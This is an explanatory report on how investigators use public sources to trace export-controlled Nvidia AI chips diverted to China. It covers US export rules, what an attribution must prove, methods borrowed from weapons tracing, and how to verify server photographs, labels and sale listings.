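# Open-source intelligence for tracing diverted AI chips and compute clusters

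## The chips, the export rules and what an investigator has to prove

Open-source intelligence means findings drawn from information that anyone may lawfully see, buy or request. Since 2022, journalists, think tanks and non-profit investigators have used it to trace the processors that train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful of these processors to China and some other countries, but restricted chips have continued to reach China, in numbers that are not well known. Investigators use photographs, sale listings, satellite images, tenders, company filings, shipping records, exposed server data and published model weights. They are looking for diversion, which is the transfer of controlled hardware away from the declared buyer, place or use without the required permission.

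Whether a transfer needed permission depends on the chip model, the date, the home country of the buyer's parent company and, since November 2026, who rents the machine. This report therefore explains the hardware and the rules before the methods.

### Chips, servers and racks

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most tracing work concerns two generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Hopper includes the H100, H800, H200 and H20, and its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. The H100 and H200 have the same logic die but different memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The H20 is a weakened Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to stay within US limits,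 and IFP rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful.

Few end users buy bare chips. The standard product is a server with eight GPUs, which fits on a pallet and can be resold singly to anyone with power and a place to put it. Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems are racks of 72 GPUs that work as one machine and weigh about 1.5 tonnes. A rack needs lifting gear, liquid cooling and a prepared building, so it is poorly suited to a small broker. The incentive to resell servers is large. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, cites one person as saying that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server and more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-GPU H200 server, roughly three times the H200 server's price a year before.

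To add up a mixed collection of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. US export rules already contain a measure that will do for this, total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{peak multiply-accumulates per second (trillions)} \times \text{bit length}$$

The factor of 2 reflects that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832. The chip and rack figures below come from the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The server rows and the last column were calculated from them.

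| Hardware | TPP | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 1 |
| Eight-GPU H100 or H200 server | 126,656 | 8 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Eight-GPU B200 server | 288,000 | 18 |
| GB200 rack (72 GPUs) | 2,592,000 | 164 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| GB300 rack (72 GPUs) | 3,888,000 | 246 |

A chip's value in H100-equivalents depends on the arithmetic precision used for the comparison. The B300's score is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which it runs three times as fast as 8-bit, by IFP's figures. Hopper chips have no 4-bit mode, and in late 2025 IFP found little sign that anyone trained large models in 4-bit. In 8-bit, a B300 is worth about 2.3 H100s. Two analysts can therefore differ by half on the computing power of the same hall of B300s, without either being wrong, because they chose different precisions.

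### The US rules in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first restrictions on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. It released a second set on 17 October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Those rules took effect on 17 November 2023 and covered more chips and more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. They restricted the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China to comply with the 2022 limits.

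The 2023 rules also added a headquarters test that is important for tracing. An exporter needs a licence to send the chips anywhere if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The test therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm. Its status became unclear after the government folded it into a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 31 May that the test predates the scheme and remains in force. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces the test to 17 November 2023.

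In April 2025 the US government extended the licence requirement to the H20 by notifying Nvidia directly, so there is no separate published rule to cite.

Policy then loosened. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Justice Department made a chip-smuggling case public the same day, according to The Wire China. The announcement became law on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own remote users. Chips must also pass independent testing in the United States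 before export, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes. A lawfully licensed H200 should therefore have travelled from Taiwan to China through the United States, and a route through Kuala Lumpur would need explaining.

The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with rental. Its purpose is to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to any data centre abroad that gives companies from China and the other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, which is equivalent to 758 H100s, 95 eight-GPU servers or five GB200 racks. The rule also requires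 licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain US-related parties, and to the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

In early December 2026, the H100 and all Blackwell chips remain closed to China, while the H20 and H200 need a licence. The licensed trade has stopped in practice. Nvidia's then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products there. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, which has yet to pass. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require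 chipmakers to track where their processors are. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia has already said it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking technology.

### China's own limits

Beijing separately controls which chips can be imported. By December 2025 Chinese regulators had banned two downgraded Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D, according to IFP. They slightly eased restrictions on the H200 in the summer of 2026, which analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James,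 2026) reports that the US is understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them must stay outside the mainland.

Many of the others seem to have stopped in Hong Kong. Reuters' sources, in a report carried by CNA, put the stockpile there at about 600,000 H200s and said that intermediaries had moved small quantities to the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so moving a licensed H200 from Hong Kong to Shenzhen may break Chinese import rules but no US rules, provided the chip stays with the buyer and use covered by its US licence. In a photograph, it would look the same as a chip exported in breach of US rules.

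There is some reason to doubt the 600,000 figure. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and in August it had described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, about a tenth of the price of an H200 inside a server even before prices tripled. Either the two unnamed people who gave the number were wrong, or most of the chips came from sales that Nvidia does not report as licensed sales to China.

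### One server, from factory to end user

Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company ordered an eight-GPU H100 server in 2024. The chips start at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes and packages most of Nvidia's processors. A chip or a whole accelerator may be shipped more than once for testing before it reaches a customer, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, a Tom's Hardware article about a report by C4ADS, a US non-profit. An unusual route at this stage is therefore weak evidence of diversion. An assembler then builds the server and sells it to a distributor, who sells it to the Malaysian company. In 2024, none of this required a US licence, provided the order was not for a company with a Chinese parent.

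If the server was for such a company and the Malaysian buyer was only a front, the violation occurred at the sale, while the server was still at the location given in the paperwork. If the buyer was genuine, the violation can come later, when the buyer resells the server to a broker. If the broker passes it to a Chinese firm's subsidiary across town, that is an unlicensed transfer within Malaysia, which is diversion even though the server crosses no border. If the broker sends it to Hong Kong or the mainland, that is smuggling, which here means diverting goods by physically moving them across a border in breach of export controls.

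The last seller in the chain may look ordinary. C4ADS found Chinese universities and research institutes buying Nvidia GPUs from small regional integrators, as part of large contracts that also covered other vendors' equipment. These end users may not know about any part of the chain that ran through Malaysia.

The server can also stay in its Malaysian data hall while a Chinese tenant starts using it. Since November 2026, such a change alone can require US authorisation, even for chips installed long before, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

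### Four routes to the same hardware

A Chinese company that trains a model on Nvidia chips may have got them through smuggling, but it may also have rented them abroad, bought them before an export control took effect, or bought them under licence. To prove smuggling, an investigator has to rule out these other explanations.

Offshore rental is probably the most important alternative. The customer uses the chips over a network, and the chips stay where the vendor sold them. In October 2026, before the new rule, the Institute for Progress estimated that offshore rental could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the rule "sets everyone back in China", which is good evidence of how much Chinese firms relied on renting. Some renting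 remains lawful without a licence, because the new control does not cover rentals below the threshold, data centres inside the United States or computing used only for commercial recommendation systems.

Export controls restrict the sale and movement of chips, so a chip that arrived in China lawfully in 2023 is still lawful in 2026. A Chinese firm can run H800s that arrived before November 2023 and H20s that arrived before April 2025 without anyone having broken a US rule.

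Licensed sales are recent but sizeable. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 272,000 older-generation chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Beijing blocked many of these sales, so fewer chips were delivered than approved.

### What an attribution has to establish

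A claim that a particular Chinese organisation holds diverted chips rests on five separate findings:

1. Which item it is. "An Nvidia server" will not do, since an H20 and an H200 fall under different rules.
2. Where it is. The same server is rented capacity in Johor and probable contraband in Shenzhen.
3. When it was there, because the rules have changed almost every year.
4. Who holds it. This means the end user, not the reseller in the advert, and behind the end user the ultimate parent company.
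5. Whether the transfer was unauthorised.

How hard the fifth is depends heavily on the answer to the first.

| Chip seen in mainland China | Lawful way in | Weight of the sighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H800 | Sales before the 2023 rules took effect | Little without a purchase date |
| H20 | Sales before April 2025; licensed sales since | Little without a purchase date |
| H200 | Licensed sales since January 2026 | Strong before 2026, weak after |
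| H100 | None known since October 2022 | Strong |
| B200, B300 | None known | Very strong: the chips are newer than the controls, so no old stock exists |

For a Blackwell server in Shenzhen, the first three findings are nearly enough to prove the case. For an H200, the investigator also has to show that no licence exists, which is difficult because the Commerce Department does not routinely publish its licensing decisions. The approvals for Tencent and the others became public only in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data that stopped at May. Anyone who had found H200s at BYD that summer would have had good reason to suspect smuggling, but no way to check whether the chips were licensed.

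Suspicious behaviour by a buyer does not prove that a sale broke the export rules. The Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a company called New Matrix, and New York Times reporters who went to its listed address found an empty building and a property manager with no record of the firm, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix may be a front for companies tied to a restricted investor. Investigators use clues like an empty office to spot shell companies in smuggling chains, but in this case the sale had a licence.

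When chips are rented out remotely, it can be unclear whether their export was legal even if all the facts are known. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, however, BIS maintains that exporting chips to a third country always needed a licence if a Chinese company was to be the remote user of more than half of the data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the rule's assertions about past deployments "contestable". An investigator might therefore document a 2024 cluster in Malaysia down to the tenant's name and still be unable to say whether the sale of its chips was unauthorised.

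## How weapons are traced from public images

Much of the method for tracing AI chips comes from work on weapons and the parts inside them. The non-profit C4ADS also studies the supply chains behind Russian weapons. After helping the New York Times look for restricted Nvidia chips in 2024, it concluded that its methods for spotting risky trade also work on computing hardware. This is true of some steps, but weapons investigators have the advantage that people film weapons and that buyers have usually signed a promise about where the weapons will stay.

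### The steps

The promise is called an end-user certificate. In it, a government buying arms abroad assures the exporting state that it will use them itself and will not pass them on without permission. If the arms later turn up with someone else, then the buyer broke its promise, the exporting state agreed to the transfer, or somebody took the arms from the buyer. An investigator working from images tries to find out which, usually in this order:

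1. Find the image. Fighters often post footage of weapons they have captured.
2. Preserve it. Posts disappear, so the investigator saves the file with its web address, account and time of posting. A hash, a short code computed from the file, will later show whether anyone has altered the copy.
3. Identify the item. Its shape gives the type of weapon, and its markings may give the maker, year and production batch.
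4. Establish place and date. Buildings or hills in the picture can be matched to satellite images, and the first posting sets the latest possible date.
5. Ask the maker or the exporting state who bought that batch.
6. Compare the answer with the end-user certificate, and ask whether the exporting state ever agreed to a re-export.

Anyone with patience can do the first four steps. The last two depend on other people answering questions or handing over documents, and investigations often stall there.

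### Bulgarian mortar shells in Darfur

On 21 November 2024, videos of a convoy captured in the desert of Darfur, in western Sudan, appeared on X and Facebook. The men filming belonged to the Joint Forces, a coalition of armed groups allied with Sudan's army. They said the convoy was taking weapons to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting the army. Gadeva and Peschard (2025), reporters with the France 24 Observers team, used the footage to trace the convoy's mortar shells to a Bulgarian factory and then to a sale to the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

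They began with the crates. One had the code BG-RSE-0082-HT burnt into the wood. International rules require such a mark on wooden packaging, and BG stands for Bulgaria. The mark was weak evidence on its own because it applies only to the crate, which anyone can reuse. The packing label was better evidence because, although it was in French and English, the packer's and quality inspector's names were in Cyrillic, and both surnames are common among Bulgarian women.

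The most useful markings were on the cardboard tubes holding the shells. They identified the contents as 81 mm high-explosive mortar shells and gave a six-digit number for each component. A weapons expert told the reporters that in Bulgaria's system, the 46 at the start of each number is the code for a manufacturer called Dunarit and the 19 at the end means 2019. Dunarit advertised shells of this type on its website, and a photograph on its Facebook page showed a crate with the same packaging code and numbers in the same format.

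The evidence for where the seizure happened was weaker. One of the armed groups in the coalition said on Facebook that it was near where Sudan, Libya and Chad meet. The captors had an obvious interest in blaming the UAE, and one of them says on camera that the country's president sent the ammunition.

Dunarit's chief executive, Petar Petrov, did not deny that his company had made the shells. He said the export contract had followed the rules, found it hard to believe that the shells had reached Sudan and questioned whether the videos were genuine. Bulgaria's export-control commission "denied categorically" that it had permitted exports to Sudan, which has been under an EU arms embargo since 1994. It said the shells had gone to the government of a country not under sanctions, but at first would not tell the reporters which.

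Two confidential sources then gave the reporters two documents, neither of which is a public record. In a delivery certificate dated 16 August 2020, the headquarters of the UAE armed forces confirmed receiving about 59,000 mortar bombs in January and February of that year, including 15,000 of the 81 mm type. The end-user certificate, from October 2019, had the same contract number and covered 105,000 bombs. In it, the Emirati army promised that the bombs would "never be transferred, re-exported, lent, rented out" without Bulgaria's written consent. Nicholas Marsh, an arms-export researcher at the Peace Research Institute in Oslo, told the reporters that the larger figure was normal, because it saves the buyer from seeking a new licence for later deliveries.

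Both documents listed the same two intermediaries. The Bulgarian supplier, ARM-BG, had four employees, and its revenue rose from about $1 million in 2018 to $106 million in 2020 before falling to $6 million in 2021, according to a commercial company database. A manager there said the sale was legal and the export application complete. The importer was International Golden Group, an Emirati company that several UN reports had linked to breaches of the arms embargo on Libya. In a 2013 case, it represented the UAE armed forces in buying Albanian cartridges that ended up in Benghazi.

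The delivery certificate did not mention Dunarit, so the documents showed that the UAE had bought shells of this type from Bulgaria at about the right time, but not that it had bought the ones in the footage. Later that month, Reuters (2025) reported evidence that it had. In a letter of 19 December 2024, Bulgaria's mission to the UN told the experts who monitor sanctions on Sudan that Bulgaria's 2019 exports to the UAE military included 81 mm rounds with the number visible in the footage. Reuters calls this a serial number, but many rounds share it, so it must be a lot number, which identifies a production batch. According to the certificate, the shells arrived in early 2020, so they may have left Bulgaria in late 2019, or there may have been two consignments.

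Bulgaria's foreign ministry told Reuters that nobody had asked for permission to re-export the shells. The UAE denies arming the RSF. When Reuters asked about the shells, Emirati officials cited the UN experts' latest annual report, which they said made clear there was no substantiated evidence against the UAE. According to Reuters, that report documents the seizure but does not discuss where the munitions came from.

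The evidence that these shells left Emirati possession without Bulgaria's consent is strong. Even if the Joint Forces had staged the scene, they would still have needed shells from a batch that Bulgaria had sold to the UAE. The claim that the UAE sent them to the RSF is less certain, because it depends on the captors' account, the convoy's route through a part of Libya held by an Emirati ally, and the importer's history. The video would look the same if the UAE had given the shells to its Libyan ally years earlier and someone there had resold them.

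Other cases make an isolated theft or resale a less likely explanation for the shells. Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (May 2026) lists the shells among three cases in which equipment "appears to have been diverted" from Emirati military stocks to the RSF. Another was a French defensive system for armoured vehicles, sold for the UAE military on terms that barred re-export, according to Human Rights Watch's *France's Troubling Silence on the UAE Role in Sudan* (2026).

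### Inspecting the weapon itself

Conflict Armament Research, an independent organisation that documents weapons in war zones, uses pictures from social media only as background. Its publication *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022) explains that the origin of such pictures is often hard to verify and that they may not show the markings needed for a trace, some of which are inside the weapon. The organisation's own teams photograph each item, record the date and coordinates, and interview the forces holding it.

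The organisation then sends the manufacturer a trace request with the markings, photographs and context. Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research said in a briefing reported by WTTL that the manufacturer has 28 days to answer and another 28 to correct the investigators' summary of its answer.

The Darfur footage shows the weapons' markings only because the men filming zoomed in on the labels. If they had filmed only the passports, there would have been little to trace. A field team can open the crate, check every tube and rule out a doctored video. But it sees only what the force in control chooses to show it, and that force is usually a party to the war. Some weapons also lack useful markings. In Sudan, Conflict Armament Research found evidence that the government had tried to obscure the origin of weapons supplied to its own forces and allied militias.

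UN panels of experts, which monitor sanctions for the Security Council, have an official standing that reporters lack. Bulgaria answered the Sudan panel in writing within a month of the seizure, but the panel could not force the UAE to cooperate as fully. Reuters reported that the panel asked for the cargo manifests of 15 flights from the UAE to Chad, and the UAE declined, citing the short deadline.

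### Western electronics in Russian weapons

Mortar shells are fairly easy to trace because a state licenses the sale and an army signs for the delivery. Ordinary electronic parts are much harder. *Silicon Lifeline* (Byrne, Somerville and Byrne, August 2022), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, examined 27 Russian military systems that had been captured in Ukraine or fired at it, including cruise missiles and electronic-warfare equipment, and found at least 450 different foreign-made components. Of these, 318 were of US origin, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). By early 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented 2,797 foreign components, 72% of them American.

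These figures do not measure how much Russia buys from each country. The 27 systems were whatever Ukraine had recovered, and RUSI counted types of component, so a part found in every missile counted the same as a part found once.

The inspectors could identify the makers, but finding out who had bought the parts was harder. Many of the components also go into microwaves and other household goods that are not subject to export controls, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022). Such parts can be sold without a licence or an end-user certificate. The manufacturer sells to a distributor, which sells to many customers, and some of those resell. The manufacturer's records may therefore show only the first sale.

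The markings are still useful for dating. Tracing showed that increasing quantities of the chips had been made after the invasion, so Blumenthal (2024), the senator who chaired the inquiry, rejected the idea that Russia was relying on pre-war stocks or chips stripped from washing machines. The same reasoning applies to Blackwell chips in China, although a manufacturing date cannot identify the buyer.

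The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined four US chipmakers and found that three, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, had failed to respond promptly to outside trace requests. None of the four audited the export compliance of all its distributors every year. Even a prompt answer may be of limited use to the public, because some manufacturers share information with Conflict Armament Research only if it does not name their distributors, according to WTTL.

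### What changes with AI chips

Like the shell, an AI server is a controlled item made by a handful of companies. It reaches its user through distributors and resellers, as the microwave part does, and these sellers may know little about each other's customers.

The biggest difference between tracing weapons and tracing AI chips is that there are fewer pictures of the chips. Armies use weapons outdoors, and whoever captures them has good reason to publish the footage. AI servers sit in locked halls, and hardly anyone benefits from publicizing them, so many of the available photographs come from people trying to sell the machines. The hardware in those pictures is also harder to identify. For example, an H100 and an H200 look much alike from outside, but different export rules apply to them.

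A server's serial number is in principle better than a lot number because it identifies a single machine, but it is hard to find someone who will match it to a sale. Bulgaria could answer the UN because it had licensed the export. A sale that needed no US licence, like the Malaysian one described earlier, leaves no licence to look up. Nvidia, the assembler and the distributor hold the sales records, but they don't have to share them with journalists.

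A chip's location also reveals less than a weapon's. Any newly delivered mortar shell in Sudan suggests that someone has broken an embargo or a promise, but a chip can be in China lawfully, and a chip abroad can serve a Chinese customer.

| Step | With weapons | With AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the trace | Footage from fighters | Needs a substitute: mostly sale listings, tenders and shipping records |
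| Preserve it | Saved file, address, time and hash | Carries over unchanged |
| Identify the item | Shape and lot number | Carries over in part: model names and part numbers count for more than looks |
| Establish place and date | Landmarks and time of posting | Carries over in part: addresses and satellite images of buildings help, but remote users leave no trace there |
| Ask for the sales history | Exporting state or maker | Carries over in part: private firms hold most of the records |
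| Compare with the buyer's promise | End-user certificate | Needs a substitute: licence terms and buyers' declarations are seldom public, so investigators check whether the buyer is a real business |

In its 2024 work, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents, rather than footage, and identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. In trade records, it also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing such chips, and that had sent "similar server hardware" to a recipient in Beijing. A lot number could have settled whether two records referred to the same mortar shells, but without a serial number in both sets of server records, C4ADS could say only that the goods were similar.

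## Photographs, videos and sale listings of AI servers

Most pictures of restricted AI servers in China come from people who are selling one or claim to be. In November 2026, an account called Compute Sisters on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, posted a video of a woman handling what she presented as an eight-GPU B300 server, according to World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*. Blackwell chips have no known lawful way into mainland China, so the video, if genuine, is close to proof of diversion. But the New York Post, which reported on the video, could not verify the listings it found, and people in the trade warned that many sellers might be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

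To check a video like this, an investigator first works out what the machine is, and then where and when somebody filmed it.

### Identifying the machine

The closed case gives the least information. A logo and the layout of the front panel usually identify the maker and often the model. The height helps a little, and analysts can measure it by counting the rack's mounting holes, since standard racks have three for every unit of 4.4 cm. Supermicro's first air-cooled B200 server took up ten units, while its Hopper server took up eight. But knowing the model is seldom enough to tell which chips are inside. Dell's XE9680, for example, comes with H100s, H200s, H20s, or accelerators from AMD or Intel.

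A picture of a server with its lid off may show the baseboard, the large circuit board on which Nvidia mounts the eight GPUs and the switch chips that connect them. Hopper boards have four switch chips and Blackwell boards have two, in the middle, so a clear picture from above can distinguish the two generations. Only text on a label or screen can distinguish an H100 from an H800, H200 or H20, because all four come in modules of the same size under similar heat sinks.

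An investigator can learn more about the building than about the chip from a server's cooling, because server makers sell both Hopper and Blackwell machines in liquid-cooled and air-cooled forms. Hoses and flat metal plates on the GPUs mean liquid cooling, which needs a hall with the right plumbing, while tall finned heat sinks and a bank of fans mean air cooling. A row of slim cards in a server may be rebuilt gaming hardware, since Chinese workshops move the chip and memory of RTX 4090 gaming cards onto new boards with slim coolers designed for servers, according to TechPowerUp.

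The most useful single picture is often of a screen showing the output of nvidia-smi, a program included with Nvidia's driver that lists the name and memory of each GPU in the machine. Its fuller report adds part and serial numbers. The memory figure helps check the name, because a careless forger may change one and forget the other.

| Chip | Memory per GPU | Other chips with the same figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
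| H100 | 80 GB | H800 |
| H800 | 80 GB | H100 |
| H20 | 96 GB, in a later version 141 GB | H200, for the later version |
| H200 | 141 GB | Later version of the H20 |
| B200 | About 180 GB | None here |
| B300 | Up to 288 GB | None here |

Anyone can edit text on a screen, though, and even an unedited screenshot does not show where the GPUs are. A laptop in Shenzhen logged in to a rented server in Johor will display the same table as one plugged into a server in the next room. Investigators can check for this with a continuous video that moves from the screen to the machine and then to its label, showing the same serial number on the screen and the label.

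### Packaging, labels and fakes

A logo on a carton identifies the company that assembled the server, but that company may know nothing about the sale. Labels are more useful because they show the part number, which identifies the configuration. The part numbers of two similar products may differ by only a digit or two, so a blurred photograph is not enough to tell them apart.

A serial number can link a server to the company that bought it. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai company, Shanghai Longteng, had 22 servers containing H800s, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. An H800 in Shanghai would normally be little evidence of diversion, but Bloomberg checked the serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sales, and they matched servers that Dell had sold to Aperia Cloud Services, a company in Singapore.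 If the servers left Singapore after the 2023 rules took effect, the transfer needed a licence. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and how the servers got to Shanghai is still unclear. The investigation was only partly open-source, because it also relied on that person and on documents submitted to the Chinese authorities.

People can also move labels, as US prosecutors allege the defendants in the Supermicro case did. Repairs can also mismatch labels and parts, without any intent to deceive. In ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*, Steve Burke, editor of the hardware review channel Gamers Nexus, said he found an accelerator at a university that seemed to be assembled from parts of defective units. A genuine label on one part of such a machine is weak evidence about the rest. Investigators can check a label by comparing it with the serial number stored in the hardware, which the driver can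 display, and then asking the maker about both.

A counterfeit can look genuine from the outside and contain no working chip. One buyer of an RTX 4090 received a card with the right weight, markings and branded cooler, but when it was taken apart, the processor was engraved plastic with a production date in 2030, according to Rambler's *WCCFTech*, a Russian summary of a hardware site's report. Counterfeits that work are much harder to make. In Marketplace's *Inside China's "superchip" black market* (2024), the New York Times reporter Ana Swanson said experts had told her that advanced chips would be very difficult to fake at scale, though some might be refurbished older ones. The practical test for an eight-GPU server is to see it run a demanding program, which a photograph cannot show.

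### Fixing the place and date

A photograph taken inside a warehouse shows no skyline to match against satellite images, but the background may include a fire-safety sign, a type of wall socket or a freight company's name on a jacket. These clues can narrow the location to a country and sometimes identify a company.

A shipping label can be more useful, since it may name the sender, the freight company and the destination airport. The first three digits of an air waybill number identify the airline, and many airlines let anyone look up a recent shipment by its number. As with the crates in Darfur, though, someone may have reused the carton, so the label may be from an earlier shipment.

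A photograph or video can be no newer than its first upload. Its earliest possible date can come from the release date of the product it shows, or from the driver version on a screen, since Nvidia publishes the date of each driver release. Release dates can also show that some advertisements don't picture the seller's own stock, without inspection of the image. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reports that Chinese distributors were advertising the B300 in July 2025, before it had reached the market. Those advertisements could not have shown the distributors' own stock, though the distributors may have been taking honest advance orders.

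A server photographed after the export controls took effect may have been imported before then. A manufacturing date on the label that is later than the controls rules this out. Otherwise, only a purchase or shipping record can show whether the import came before the controls.

Sellers often borrow photographs from makers' brochures, product reviews and one another. A reverse image search will find some of these, especially if the investigator also tries cropped and mirrored versions. Finding no match is weak evidence that a picture is original, because general search engines cover Chinese apps poorly. Generated images are harder to detect because there is no earlier copy to find. An image generator may well get the number of ports or the board layout wrong, so an investigator can check both against the maker's photographs. Some image files also carry a record of how they were made, but social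 media sites often remove it. The best check for both borrowed and generated images is to ask the seller for a new video that shows the serial label and a handwritten note with that day's date. A seller who has the machine can make one in a minute, but a refusal proves little because a real smuggler also has reasons to refuse.

An account's history helps to distinguish a trader from a throwaway scam. WireScreen, which researches Chinese businesses, studied the reseller Foshan Runli Technology, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. Runli registered in 2017, had run an Alibaba shop for about four years and opened a Russian-language Telegram channel in July 2023. On 15 September 2026 it advertised one B300 server there, and on 12 October it offered 80, which it said were in Malaysia and could be shipped to Russia through Hong Kong.

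Trade records show that Runli had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over the past three years. They don't show who made the processors, and WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips. The records are good evidence that Runli sells hardware to Russia, but there is almost no evidence that it had 80 B300 servers, which would be worth perhaps $80 million at the prices Reuters reported in April. The jump from one server to 80 in four weeks looks more like a broker passing on someone else's offer than a company selling its own stock.

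### Surveys of the market

Reporters can also question sellers directly, as two American newspapers did in the summer of 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) summarises both surveys. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and spoke to 25 of them. Many had dozens of chips available each month. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11.

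Sellers found by the Journal promised delivery within weeks, and some offered eight-GPU servers for about $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market*. The newspaper also found a courier, a Chinese student who said he had carried six Nvidia cards out of Singapore in his luggage for $600. He had declared them at $100 each, according to Shilov's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*. Small sellers could get stock this way, but moving the GPUs for 32 servers would take more than 40 such trips.

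The Times reported much larger deals in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* (Swanson and Fu). One vendor in Shenzhen told its reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another business owner said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photographs and a message arranging the April delivery with his supplier for $103 million.

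Two thousand chips would fill 250 servers, so the price works out to about $410,000 per server, which is above the Journal's figure but believable for a restricted product. However, both the photographs and the message came from the seller, who had a reason to look well connected. The Times had other evidence for its general conclusion that the trade was active, including interviews with more than 85 officials, executives and analysts, as well as the procurement documents that it and C4ADS had found, but none of this confirms that particular delivery.

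The surveys are good evidence that many people were offering restricted chips in 2024, but much weaker evidence of how many chips there were. Analysts have since used the seller counts to estimate totals anyway. The two newspapers probably met some of the same sellers. Old counts also get reused. In July 2025, Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* gave "more than 70 distributors" as a current figure, which looks like the Journal's count from a year before.

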